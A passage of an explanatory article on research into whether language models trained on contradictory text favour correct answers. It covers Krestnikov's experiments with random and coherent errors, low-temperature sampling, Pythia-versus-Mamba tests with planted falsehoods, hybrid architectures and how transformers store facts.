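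Against coherent errors, the correct answers received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability across the four sizes. The wrong solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average, which could put the correct answers below 50% even if the models didn't favour the false rule. An imperfect model loses some probability at every character to continuations that never occur, so longer solutions lose more. If it gave each character a probability of 0.8, an extra 0.58 characters would multiply a solution's probability by 0.88 and lower its share from 50% to about 47%.

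The evidence supports the length explanation fairly well. When Krestnikov looked only at problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share of the correct answer was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In another body of text, where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution, the figures were 49.3% to 49.9%. Replacing single characters with longer tokens raised the smallest model's pair accuracy against coherent errors from 43.5% to 49.3%. None of these comparisons shows a preference for the truth.

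### When errors outnumber correct answers

In a harder test of the random-error result, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and up to four times with different wrong ones. The 86-million-parameter models produced these shares, averaged over two training runs:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Neutral share | Measured share | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points |
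| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points |

The first measured value is lower than 59.0% because this comparison covers a broader set of problems. Among solutions of equal length, the excess was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points, so it still grew as errors became more common, but less steeply. With four wrong answers for every correct one, the models still assigned nearly two-thirds of the probability to wrong answers.

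Research on noisy labels, where some training examples carry wrong answers, has produced similar results. Krestnikov cites two findings from 2017 as parallels: neural networks can memorise entirely random labels, but they can also learn the right pattern despite massive label noise. The transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained with 10% wrong labels learned the right pattern. Krestnikov adds a comparison with coherent errors, which a network can learn as easily as the correct rule.

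Correct mathematics may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to whether the training text contradicts itself. In an exploratory run described in an earlier version of the preprint, Krestnikov trained models only on wrong solutions, and they still gave the correct solution the higher probability in 54% to 60% of pairs. He suggested that correct derivations may contain simpler numbers and more consistent signs, or that small differences in format or length remained. He argues that such regularities would also have helped correct answers against coherent errors, but correct answers had no advantage there. This supports the difference he found between the two kinds of error, but some of the 9 points could still come from these regularities.

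### The claims that fell with the old measure

Early versions treated an experiment with several false rules as the most revealing one. For each type of problem, the program had N false rules and picked one at random for every problem. In the smallest models, pair accuracy rose as follows:

| False rules | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 88.3% |

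The flaw in the measure explains the jump between one false rule and two as well as the compression argument does. In a model that matches the frequencies, two equally common false rules give each wrong answer 25% of the probability, so the correct answer, at 50%, wins every comparison. The jump had looked like direct support for the compression argument because the second rule forces the sender to use a bit per problem to encode the choice. Krestnikov now reports this experiment as a negative control, which shows what the measure does when there is no preference to find.

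He also claimed at first that a model could favour correct solutions even when incorrect ones far outnumbered them. When only 10% of the solutions were correct and the errors were random, pair accuracy was 67%, a figure he later revised to 59.9%. A correct answer can be rare and still be more common than any single error, as the last row of the table of imaginary models shows. In the revised preprint, he no longer treats the result as evidence of a preference.

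Early versions also used gzip, a file-compression program, as an independent check. Across nine experimental conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where the wrong solutions compressed less well than the correct ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68 and a p-value of 0.042. In the latest version, the correlation is 0.67, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the method, and is reported as not significant. Even a lower p-value would be weak evidence of a preference, because a greater variety of errors both makes a file harder to compress and splits the probability among more wrong answers. Pair accuracy and the compression gap could therefore rise together without any preference.

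For the same reason, a result on web text is now weak evidence. An early version of the paper described a model of about a billion parameters, trained on educational web pages with 8% contradictory mathematics mixed in. Pair accuracy was 77% with random errors and 47% with coherent ones, from one training run each. The latest version reports web-text results for a model of 490 million parameters and calls them purely descriptive, because correcting them would require listing all the wrong answers, which nobody can do.

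These revisions removed the most direct evidence that compression causes the preference, and in August 2026 Krestnikov ran a more suitable test. The earlier experiment chose among the false rules at random, so nothing in a problem revealed which rule would apply. In the new experiment, the choice followed a pattern that a network could learn. A network that learns it no longer needs separate information for each problem, so the false system becomes compact again despite having several rules. If description length matters, this change should alter the corrected share, which measures how much probability the correct answers receive.

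The share did shift, and Krestnikov followed the effect up to models with 3.08 billion parameters. He interprets the shift as a result of compression but does not claim to have isolated compression as the cause. The training texts with learnable and random choices were not matched in other respects, and some of the shares lay below the neutral value for reasons he could not identify. For the models with more than a billion parameters, training also covered only about 44% of the text.

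In one result, a false answer that followed a single rule still lost probability to the correct one, so following a rule is evidently not enough to put an error on equal terms with the truth. This doesn't fit well with the simple contrast between random and coherent errors. The compression argument can explain this if the false rule is harder for a transformer to encode than the correct one, but that explanation needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which answer gained probability.

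### Frequency and built-in checks

If a false rule is as easy to learn as the correct one, the more common rule should win. The smallest models behaved this way when trained on the text where each problem appeared once. The correct answer won 47.2% of the comparisons when half the solutions followed the false rule, 27.8% when 60% did, and 9.6% when 80% did. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so the splitting problem does not affect these figures.

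Pair accuracy measures how often the correct answer gets a higher probability than the false one, and ignores the size of the difference. The false answer won 72% of the comparisons in the 40/60 mix, but this doesn't mean that it received 72% of the probability. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the correct answer a 40% probability on every problem, so the false answer would win every comparison. The experiment shows that the majority version tends to win, but it doesn't show that the models give that version more probability than its share of the training text.

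Models can also favour the correct answer over a consistent false rule when the text contains a way of checking it. Krestnikov added a verification step to each solution, such as substituting the result back into the equation. Correct solutions always left a remainder of zero, whereas the false rule left a remainder that was hard to predict because it depended on the numbers in the problem. The smallest models favoured the correct version in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 44.3% on the same tasks without the verification step.

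This supports the idea that an error is harder to learn when it conflicts with the text around it. The strength of the effect depended on the check. In an earlier version's breakdown, the figure for correct solutions was 95.8% when the check reversed a chain of arithmetic operations, but only 34.8% when it involved tangent lines. The tangent check used an approximation whose own error hid the mistake caused by the false rule.

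The benefit did not extend to ordinary problems with no verification step, where Krestnikov found that the same models chose the correct answer in only 43.3% of pairs. They had learned that solutions tend to end with a clean check, but this had not led them to assign less probability to the false rule elsewhere. The figures for checked solutions also fell as the models got larger, to 60.5% at 86 million parameters, but he does not treat this as a trend because he did not measure the corrected share in this experiment.

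### Changing the names in Wikipedia

Mathematics has rules from which a network can work out answers it hasn't seen. To test whether the contrast holds for ordinary prose, Krestnikov used software to replace names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with others of the same type. In the random version, a paragraph on French history might mention the Japanese city of Kumamoto. In the coherent version, every replacement followed a fixed list, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Half of the training text was original and half was altered.

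Models trained with the consistent replacements gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of 2,000 new pairs. They did not favour the real names, which is the result expected from the renaming argument.

With random replacements, the original won 69.5% to 71.5% of the pairs. This result cannot show a preference for the truth, although early versions presented it as the same preference that had appeared in mathematics. A name can have thousands of possible replacements, so a model that merely matched the frequencies would choose the original almost every time, which puts the neutral value close to 100%.

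Krestnikov tried to apply the corrected share to paragraphs with a single altered name, using the three categories with the fewest replacements, but this still left an average of 2,764 wrong versions of each paragraph. His control models, trained only on the original Wikipedia text, should have given nearly all the probability to the real names, but their share was between 1.7% and 5.6%. At 5.6%, the wrong names together are about 17 times as probable as the right one, although the right name is still some 160 times as probable as the average wrong one. The measure fails here because there are so many wrong versions. It remains unknown whether random factual errors in prose are at any disadvantage beyond being individually rare.

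### Whether the transformer's design contributes

All of these experiments used transformers, so they cannot show that the small preference for correct answers is specific to transformers. Testing whether attention makes a difference would require comparing them with an LSTM or a state-space model trained on the same contradictory problems.

Besides his GPT-2-style models, Krestnikov trained a transformer with the newer design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It had 28 layers and 420 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Its pair accuracy was 86.8% with random errors and 50.6% with coherent ones, close to the 85.2% and 51.0% he first reported for his largest GPT-2-style model. An early version of his paper concluded that the effect did not depend on the transformer's design.

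On the corrected measure, the two designs no longer give the same result, so the network's design may have some effect after all. Qwen3 differs from GPT-2 in how it marks token positions, organises attention and rescales values between layers, and in its activation function. Any of these could be responsible. The difference could also come from the measure, since a design that spreads more stray probability over the wrong answers would get a lower share without favouring errors in any useful sense. Krestnikov lists this dependence on architecture among the limitations of his method.

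All the evidence comes from one person's preprint, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication. But the preprint documents more than 500 training runs, and its code, training-text generators and individual run results are public. The August experiments took only about 45 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so another group could repeat them cheaply. The most damaging evidence against the early claims also came from the author's own controls, which is a reason to take the surviving results seriously.

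Extending these findings to commercial language models is a much larger step. In the mathematical experiments, every problem has exactly one correct answer, the errors come from a known program, and correct and incorrect answers appear in the same format. Human mistakes fall between random and coherent, because people mistype dates in many ways but also repeat the same misconceptions. The null result for coherent errors is better supported than the preference for correct answers over random errors, because it does not depend on the faulty measure and appears at every size of the GPT-2-style models, in Qwen3 and in Wikipedia text. The evidence for the preference is a 9-point excess in models that are tiny by current standards.

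### Models that outperform their sources

A model can be more accurate than the text it learned from without preferring the truth. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the training data. They call this transcendence, and they prove that sampling at a low temperature can make it possible.

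Temperature is a setting that software applies when it picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the options that were already most probable. In the earlier example, the correct answer had a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong ones had 0.05 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities, which gives 0.25 for the correct answer and 0.0025 for each wrong one. After rescaling, the correct answer has a probability of 91%, although the model's weights and the knowledge they contain have not changed.

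A similar intuition applies to the chess result. If weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good move, the good move will be the most common one in many positions, and a program that always picks the most common move will avoid many of the blunders. The splitting that made Krestnikov's pairwise test misleading therefore does improve accuracy when the software concentrates on the most probable answer. This improvement comes from the variety of the errors and the sampling method, so an architecture without any bias would benefit too.

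Low temperature filters out scattered mistakes but not a coherent error, where the mistaken texts all give the same wrong answer. If the correct answer and a single wrong one each have a probability of 0.5, they remain equally likely at every temperature. If the wrong answer is more common, at 0.6 to 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises its probability to 0.69.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, examined which properties of the training data allow a model to surpass its sources. They used a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them) to generate text from simulated experts, each with their own areas of knowledge. They distinguish three routes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. The chess example belongs to the first, since the model benefits from errors that cancel out. Several kinds of diversity in the data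 helped the models do better than the experts, so much of the explanation again lies in the training text.

Some evidence from trained models suggests that real errors are often too similar to cancel out. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* tested whether taking the most common answer makes AI systems more truthful when answers are hard to check. The experimenters polled many language models, or the same model many times, on several question-answering and forecasting tasks. Polling usually did not help, because the models often made the same mistakes, and their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right. The study did not train models on contradictory text, so its results don't show whether the shared mistakes came from shared training data, similar fine-tuning or similar network design.

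## Replacing attention while the training data stays the same

Testing whether attention itself affects accuracy requires pairs of models trained on the same text, one with attention and one without. Such pairs exist because Mamba, the best-known state-space model, was trained on the same public dataset as an existing family of transformers.

### How the two designs carry earlier text forward

An attention layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a name from ten pages back is in principle as available as one from the last line. Storing them takes a lot of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one standard attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters needs 512 mebibytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens. The recurrent layer they used instead needs about one mebibyte, however long the text is.

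A state-space layer keeps only a fixed list of numbers, the state, and updates it at each token:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ  and  yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the layer's output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B what the layer writes into the state, and C what it reads out. If A multiplied every entry of the state by 0.9 at each step, a token's contribution would fall to 35% after ten more tokens and to 0.5% after fifty. Trained models can learn much slower decay, and Mamba lets B and C depend on the current token, so it can give a name more weight in the state than a comma. The state still has a fixed size. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) calls such a memory "fading" and notes that state-space models typically do worse than attention at recalling information from distant text.

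This difference should affect faithfulness more than free recall. To answer a question about a long document, the network has to retrieve a particular name from many tokens earlier, which attention does by looking it up. A free-recall question may be only a dozen tokens long, so the network has little context to retain.

### Five matched pairs

Sadi and colleagues tested this expectation with five pairs of models, each made up of a Pythia transformer and a Mamba model of similar size. The sizes ranged from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and used the same tokenizer. All were base models and generated text by taking the most probable next token at each step.

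To test free recall, the experimenters asked the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short and mostly obscure factual questions. Each model answered three correctly, and both stated a wrong fact on 182 of the questions. The scores are equal but so close to zero that the test could easily have missed a difference. The 95% confidence interval for each score runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so one design could be several times as accurate as the other.

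The second experiment asked easier questions about 111 facts: 56 national capitals, 16 currencies, 15 authors of well-known books, 12 chemical symbols, 9 painters and 3 facts about planets. Each model first answered all the questions without accompanying text. The Mamba model gave more correct answers in every pair. These scores may partly measure whether a base model recognises the question format, because Pythia-1B answered only 27 questions correctly while the smaller Pythia-410M answered 41. They give no sign that attention improves free recall.

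For the planted-falsehood test, the experimenters then placed a false version of each fact among unrelated true statements such as "Birds lay eggs". Each text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came first, in the middle or last. This gave six items per fact and 666 in total.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without text, of 111 | Planted falsehood repeated, of 666 | Repeated in 31-line texts |
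|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 / 15 | 312 / 271 | 38.4% / 36.9% |
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 | 94.6% / 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 | 97.3% / 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 | 96.4% / 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 | 95.5% / 76.3% |

At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 97.6% of the items and Mamba on 85.0%. Pythia alone repeated it on 90 items, and Mamba alone on 6. The paper gives a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, which somewhat overstates the certainty because the test counts six versions of one fact as six independent observations. A 90-to-6 split is large enough that a more cautious analysis would still find a difference.

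When the Mamba models didn't repeat the falsehood, they mostly gave the true answer. At the four larger sizes, they gave the true answer on 20% to 68% of the long-text items, compared with at most 4.2% for Pythia. Four transformers from other families, trained on different text, repeated the falsehood on at least 98.8% of these items, so repeating it isn't peculiar to Pythia.

The prompt asked for answers from the text alone, so the Mamba models did better than the transformers on factuality here but worse on faithfulness.

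### Whether Mamba had read the planted line

A model could also resist a falsehood by failing to read it. To check for this, Sadi and colleagues planted the true statement instead and looked at facts that the model had got wrong without any text, so a correct answer had to come from the planted line. With 31-line texts, Mamba-790M got all 14 such facts right and Mamba-2.8B got 7 of 8. The results are less reassuring for the other two sizes. Mamba-370M got 43 of 57 and Mamba-1.4B only 4 of 6, while the matching Pythia models got 68 of 70 and 28 of 28. They set aside the smallest pair of models because both often failed to read the line.

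They also checked whether Mamba resisted falsehoods only because it knew more of the facts. On the 279 long-text items about facts that both 2.8-billion-parameter models knew, Pythia still repeated the falsehood on 264 and Mamba on 210 of them. Mamba also repeated the falsehood less often than Pythia in the other three model pairs.

The paper interprets this as Mamba weighing the text against its stored knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the planted line leaves a weaker trace in the state, so the model gives the stored answer instead. Several results fit this explanation. Mamba-2.8B repeated the falsehood on 93.7% of items with 9-line texts but on 76.3% with 31-line texts. Within the longer texts, its rate was 86.5% when the planted line came last and 63.1% when it was in the middle. Pythia-2.8B stayed between 93.7% and 98.2% in every position. The paper acknowledges that its reading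 control can't rule out that Mamba reads the line less reliably when the line conflicts with a stored fact.

A fading trace can't fully explain the results, because the kind of fact also mattered. In the longer texts, the four larger Mamba models repeated 67% of the false claims about capitals and planets, but only 35% of those about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols. A book and its author, or gold and "Au", occur together so often in text that the stored association is probably very strong. Whether a model repeats the false claim seems to depend on whether that association is stronger than the trace of the planted line. This would apply whether or not the association is true, so a strongly stored misconception should resist correction in the same way.

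Size had no consistent effect. As the models got larger, Mamba's rate with 31-line texts rose from 50.8% to 70.9%, fell to 29.4% and rose again to 76.3%. Knowledge doesn't explain the drop, since the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter models had learned almost the same number of facts. Only one model was trained at each size, so chance variation between training runs could be responsible. In a pilot with 24 more familiar facts and nine-line texts, both 2.8-billion models repeated the falsehood on all 72 items, while at 1.4 billion Pythia repeated it on 70 and Mamba on 17. The gap between the two largest models therefore appeared only in the main test, which used less familiar facts and longer texts.

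The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of attention. Pythia has separate feed-forward layers, while Mamba performs most of their function in the same block as the mixer, and the training settings differed. The result therefore applies to the two model families as wholes. It is limited to artificial English texts, automatic scoring and base models with at most 3 billion parameters.

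### Twenty tasks with mostly unmatched models

An earlier and much broader comparison seems to point the other way. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated transformers, recurrent models (including state-space models) and hybrids of recurrent layers and attention on 20 tests of factuality and faithfulness. The models had up to 70 billion parameters. Neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more often overall, but the two groups differed on two tests.

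The recurrent and hybrid models did badly on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. FalconMamba scored 0.7 out of 100, against 17.5 for Falcon, a transformer of similar size. Jamba, a hybrid, scored 0.4, against 31.9 for the transformer Mixtral. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models may not store rare facts in their weights the way attention models do.

MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. A prompt might ask for a version of "better late than never" that ends in "early", and a model fails if it produces the familiar ending. FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9, while Jamba scored 69.3 and Mixtral 36.1. The paper suggests that recurrent models may rely less on memorised text and more on the prompt.

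These are comparisons of products more than of architectures. Falcon and FalconMamba share a developer and a name, but they belong to different generations and were trained on different text. Jamba and Mixtral come from different companies. A low PopQA score could reflect fewer rare facts in the training text, and a low MemoTrap score could reflect more proverbs in it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training make direct comparison difficult.

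The scores of 0.7 and 0.4 also look suspiciously low as measures of knowledge. On TriviaQA, another free-recall test, FalconMamba scored 64.1, Falcon 58.7 and Jamba 58.3. PopQA covers rarer facts, so lower scores are expected, but a model that answers most trivia questions should know more than one obscure fact in a hundred. Both tests required an exact match with a reference answer. The TriviaQA prompts included eight worked examples, which show a model the expected form, but the PopQA results aren't labelled as using any. FalconMamba may have lost points for phrasing its answers differently, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

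The same study also tested the Pythia and Mamba models, which do share their training text. Its appendix gives these scores:

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | PopQA | TriviaQA, 8 examples | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 0.0 / 1.9 | 0.3 / 3.6 | 72.4 / 71.6 |
| 410M / 370M | 1.6 / 1.6 | 9.1 / 12.3 | 64.1 / 59.9 |
| 1B / 790M | 2.5 / 7.5 | 14.1 / 20.1 | 54.4 / 50.0 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 4.7 / 8.5 | 18.7 / 26.8 | 56.6 / 47.5 |
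| 2.8B / 2.8B | 6.0 / 11.9 | 27.4 / 36.7 | 51.0 / 47.3 |

Both main results reverse when the models are trained on the same data. Mamba did better on rare facts in four pairs and tied in the fifth, and Pythia did better on MemoTrap in all five. Huang and colleagues noticed that these families did not fit their pattern and suggested that it emerges only with more training, since these models were trained on 300 billion tokens and most of the others on more than a trillion. That could be right, but if differences in the training text had produced the pattern, it would also disappear in these pairs, because their training text is the same.

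### Instruction tuning and the mixer

Huang and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Average faithfulness rose with instruction tuning for almost all the transformers, including by 10.1 points for LLaMA3-8B and 13.0 for Gemma2-27B, but fell by 0.7 for Falcon. Among the recurrent and hybrid models, it changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points for two sizes of RecurrentGemma and 0.3 for FalconMamba, and fell by 6.9 for Jamba. Factuality showed no consistent trend in either group.

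The paper's two possible explanations are that recurrent models are already faithful before tuning, or that they need a different method to become more faithful. As before, the comparison is weakened because each developer used its own tuning data. The largest fall, 6.9 points, is especially doubtful because the paper's list of models pairs the original Jamba with an instruction-tuned version of a later release, Jamba 1.5 Mini. The two models therefore differ in generation as well as in stage of training.

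Similarly, Mamba lost its lead over Pythia on faithfulness as the models grew, but kept it on factuality. Mamba's average faithfulness was 34.4 at 130 million parameters and 34.5 at 2.8 billion, while Pythia's rose from 25.1 to 35.5. On factuality, Mamba scored higher than Pythia at every matched size, with 29.1 against 25.8 at the largest.

### Replacing the layers of a single model

To control for training data, Huang and colleagues then replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in one transformer, LLaMA3-8B, with Mamba layers and trained the new layers to predict text. Removing trained layers is itself damaging, so they made a second set of models in which they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state and retrained them on the same text. They then gave both sets the same instruction tuning.

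| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Factuality before tuning | Factuality after | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention reset | 43.2 | 44.0 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 42.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| 50% of attention reset | 39.0 | 40.6 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 39.1 | 39.6 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

The original model had scored 48.1 for factuality and 37.6 for faithfulness, so retraining recovered only part of the loss. Before tuning, the choice of mixer made almost no difference to factuality. Mamba also showed no consistent disadvantage on questions without accompanying text. It scored 36.3 against the reset version's 36.8 when a quarter of the layers changed, and 33.7 against 31.7 when half did. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrent layers are bad at free recall, although the paper doesn't report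 results on rare facts separately for these models.

Before tuning, Mamba scored about four points higher on faithfulness. After tuning, the gap was 0.2 points in one comparison and 0.3 points in the opposite direction in the other. Huang and colleagues emphasise the size of the improvement and conclude that attention gains more from instruction tuning. The final scores suggest another explanation, that the reset attention layers had not finished recovering and tuning gave them the training they still needed. The starting points may also have been unequal. *Priming* (2026), a later method for turning a transformer into a hybrid, initialises the hybrid with the transformer's weights. If the Mamba layers inherited weights in this way while the reset layers started from random ones, Mamba would have had a head start unrelated to faithfulness. Longer retraining from equal starting points could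 test both hypotheses.

Every version in this experiment also kept at least half of its original attention layers, along with feed-forward layers that had been trained with attention. The experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing some attention layers, but it doesn't show what a pure state-space model would have learned from the same text.

### Whether recurrent models obey the text more or less

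Huang and colleagues say recurrent models have an inherent ability to follow their context, but in the experiments by Sadi and colleagues, the Mamba models followed it less than transformers did. Much of this conflict comes from comparing unmatched models, because in the matched Pythia and Mamba pairs, the transformers followed the text more often on both MemoTrap and the planted-falsehood test. It is still unclear why FalconMamba and Jamba did so well on MemoTrap.

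Text length, as well as training data, might explain the results. A MemoTrap prompt is only a line or two long, and the instruction comes right before the model has to act on it, so a fixed-size state has had little time to lose it. In the planted-falsehood test, the state had to hold information from up to 30 other lines, and Mamba's deference fell as their number grew. Recurrent models might therefore follow recent text at least as well as transformers do, but lose track of earlier text.

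A second hypothesis is that a high MemoTrap score can mean either that a model obeyed the instruction or that it had never memorised the proverb, in which case it can't fall into the trap. Pythia's scores fell from 72.4 at 160 million parameters to 42.4 at 12 billion, so the highest score came from the smallest model, which also knew the least. (The paper's text says that these models improve with size, but its own table shows the opposite.) Sadi and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating their comparison on facts that both models knew. Ignorance seems a less likely explanation for FalconMamba's score, since it did well on trivia, but the study didn't separately test whether it knew the proverbs.

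The two kinds of conflict also differ in content, and a network could handle them differently. A proverb is a fixed sequence of words, while a capital is a fact that thousands of differently worded sentences express. Huang and colleagues list a test closer to planted falsehoods, NQ-Swap, which changes a passage so that it contradicts the usual answer, but their table of complete results has no column for it. Running the matched pairs on planted facts in texts ranging from one line to several hundred would separate the effect of length from that of content.

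### Hybrids: recall from the text

Many recent alternatives to the transformer are hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. Their developers hope to combine the small memory of recurrent layers with the exact lookup of attention. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) gives theoretical support for this, using a recall task in which the model must first work out a hidden variable from the text. A transformer needs attention windows whose combined size grows in proportion to the length of the text, and a pure state-space model needs a large state. A small hybrid can solve the task by using its recurrent part to find the variable and attention to retrieve the item.

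Experiments with matched data also show that the mixer matters for recall from the text. For *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. The designs included pure Mamba, pure attention and hybrids that ran the two kinds of layer in sequence or side by side. At both sizes tested, about 430 million and 1.3 billion parameters, hybrids did best. Models of similar design clustered more closely in recall scores than in commonsense reasoning scores. The attention layers could use only the previous 2,000 tokens, so the pure-attention models were weaker at long range than ordinary transformers.

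The hybrids that ran the layers in sequence did better at recall from shorter texts, while those that ran them in parallel did better with longer ones. Lee and colleagues improved recall without changing the architecture by continuing training on text that contained paraphrases of its own sentences. This beat DeciMamba, an architectural modification intended to improve recall, by an average of 12.7 points. Recall from the text therefore depends partly on the training data, even if the mixer strongly influences it.

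Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what attention and recurrence each contribute in trained hybrid models. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a passage, then erased either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state before asking a question. When the passage contained a small dictionary or list, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the keys and values, and their accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed when the passage contained an instruction such as "answer only in French". The models followed it 70% to 80% as well as usual with only the recurrent state, but only about 1% of the time with only the keys and values.

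They could still name the requested language from the attention store, even while answering in English. The experimenters also combined the attention store from one passage with the recurrent state from another. On at least 99% of items, the answer took its content from the first passage and its language from the second. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were a side effect of erasing half the memory, which the paper raises as a limitation.

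With only the recurrent state, the models also often answered that "sleep" had been on a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream". After "sunflower" and "moonlight", they accepted "sunlight". With only the attention store, they correctly rejected both. A memory that preserves the general topic but not the exact words could lead a model to attribute plausible statements to a document that doesn't contain them. Afendulev and colleagues did not test summaries or planted falsehoods, so this remains a conjecture. The complete failure of the recurrent state also doesn't apply to pure state-space models, which have no attention to rely on and retain partial recall.

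### Hybrids: recall from the weights

The largest controlled comparison also covers free recall. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, to match an existing transformer, Olmo 3, as closely as they could. Both models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers use attention limited to the previous few thousand tokens. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent and can overwrite the value stored under a key when a new one arrives. The remaining quarter use full attention in both models.

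| Test of the base model | Source of the answer | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy | Weights | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Natural Questions | Weights | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| SQuAD | Passage | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| CoQA | Passage | 72.8 | 67.4 |
| DROP | Passage | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Long text | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | Long text | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid did better on both tests of free recall. When the models were given a passage, the hybrid scored lower on two of the three question-answering tests and on RULER's shortest texts, but higher on RULER's longest texts. These RULER figures use the same method of extending both models to long texts. The method chosen for the released hybrid gives a score of 85.0 at 64,000 tokens. On PopQA, where other hybrids had done so badly, Olmo Hybrid scored 25.1 and Olmo 3 scored 20.8 after an initial stage of post-training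 on reasoning examples. After two further stages, the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points.

The gains in free recall are better evidence of efficient learning than of any preference for true statements. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and it also improved on mathematics and many other subjects. A network that learns more from each token will store more of whatever the text contains. However, before the later stages of base-model training, the hybrid was 1.7 points behind on a group of tests that included free recall. The two designs were also closely but not perfectly matched, because Merrill and colleagues changed the batch size and some of the data in a later stage, and there was only one full-scale run of each design.

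Falcon Mamba, which has no attention, answers factual questions well from its weights but retrieves almost nothing from a long document. In the same evaluation, it scored 67.1 on Jeopardy and 35.1 on Natural Questions, higher than either Olmo model. On RULER, it scored 68.2 with texts of 4,000 tokens, 23.8 with 16,000 and zero with 64,000. Its training text was different from the Olmo models', so these scores don't show which design is better at recalling facts from its weights.

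None of these hybrid experiments measured the effect of a false statement in the document. Sadi and colleagues call hybrids an obvious next case for their test, which now requires less training to run. *Priming* converts a trained transformer into a hybrid using less than 0.5% of the original pretraining tokens, and has already compared several kinds of recurrent layer while keeping the source model and data fixed. Testing a series of these hybrids, each with fewer attention layers, on documents containing false statements would show whether reliance on the text declines gradually as attention layers are replaced or persists as long as a few remain.

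## How facts are stored and how a signal for truth arises

In the matched comparisons, replacing attention with recurrent layers reduced the models' free recall only slightly or not at all. Tracing how a transformer recalls a single fact helps to explain this, because attention performs only some of the steps. None of the steps checks whether the fact is true.

### How a transformer recalls one fact

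The standard account goes back to Mor Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 described feed-forward layers as a kind of memory, and Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 traced individual facts through GPT models. In the earlier example, "Mike Trout plays for the", the early layers join the surname to "Mike" at the position of "Trout", and feed-forward layers add information associated with the full name, such as his sport and his team. Attention then copies the team to the position of the final "the". What it copies depends on the rest of the sentence, so after "Mike Trout was born in" it would copy a place instead. The output layer compares the numbers at the last position with the stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and "Angels" matches best.

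The memory in a feed-forward layer is easiest to see when one writes the layer as a sum:

FF(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here h is the list of numbers arriving at a position. Each key kᵢ is a pattern that the layer responds to, and the value vᵢ is what the layer adds when h matches that pattern. The activation function σ keeps the contribution of poor matches small. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the key matches "The capital city of France is" and the value represents "Paris". Training sets both the keys and the values, so the layer supplies whichever answer was most common in the training text.

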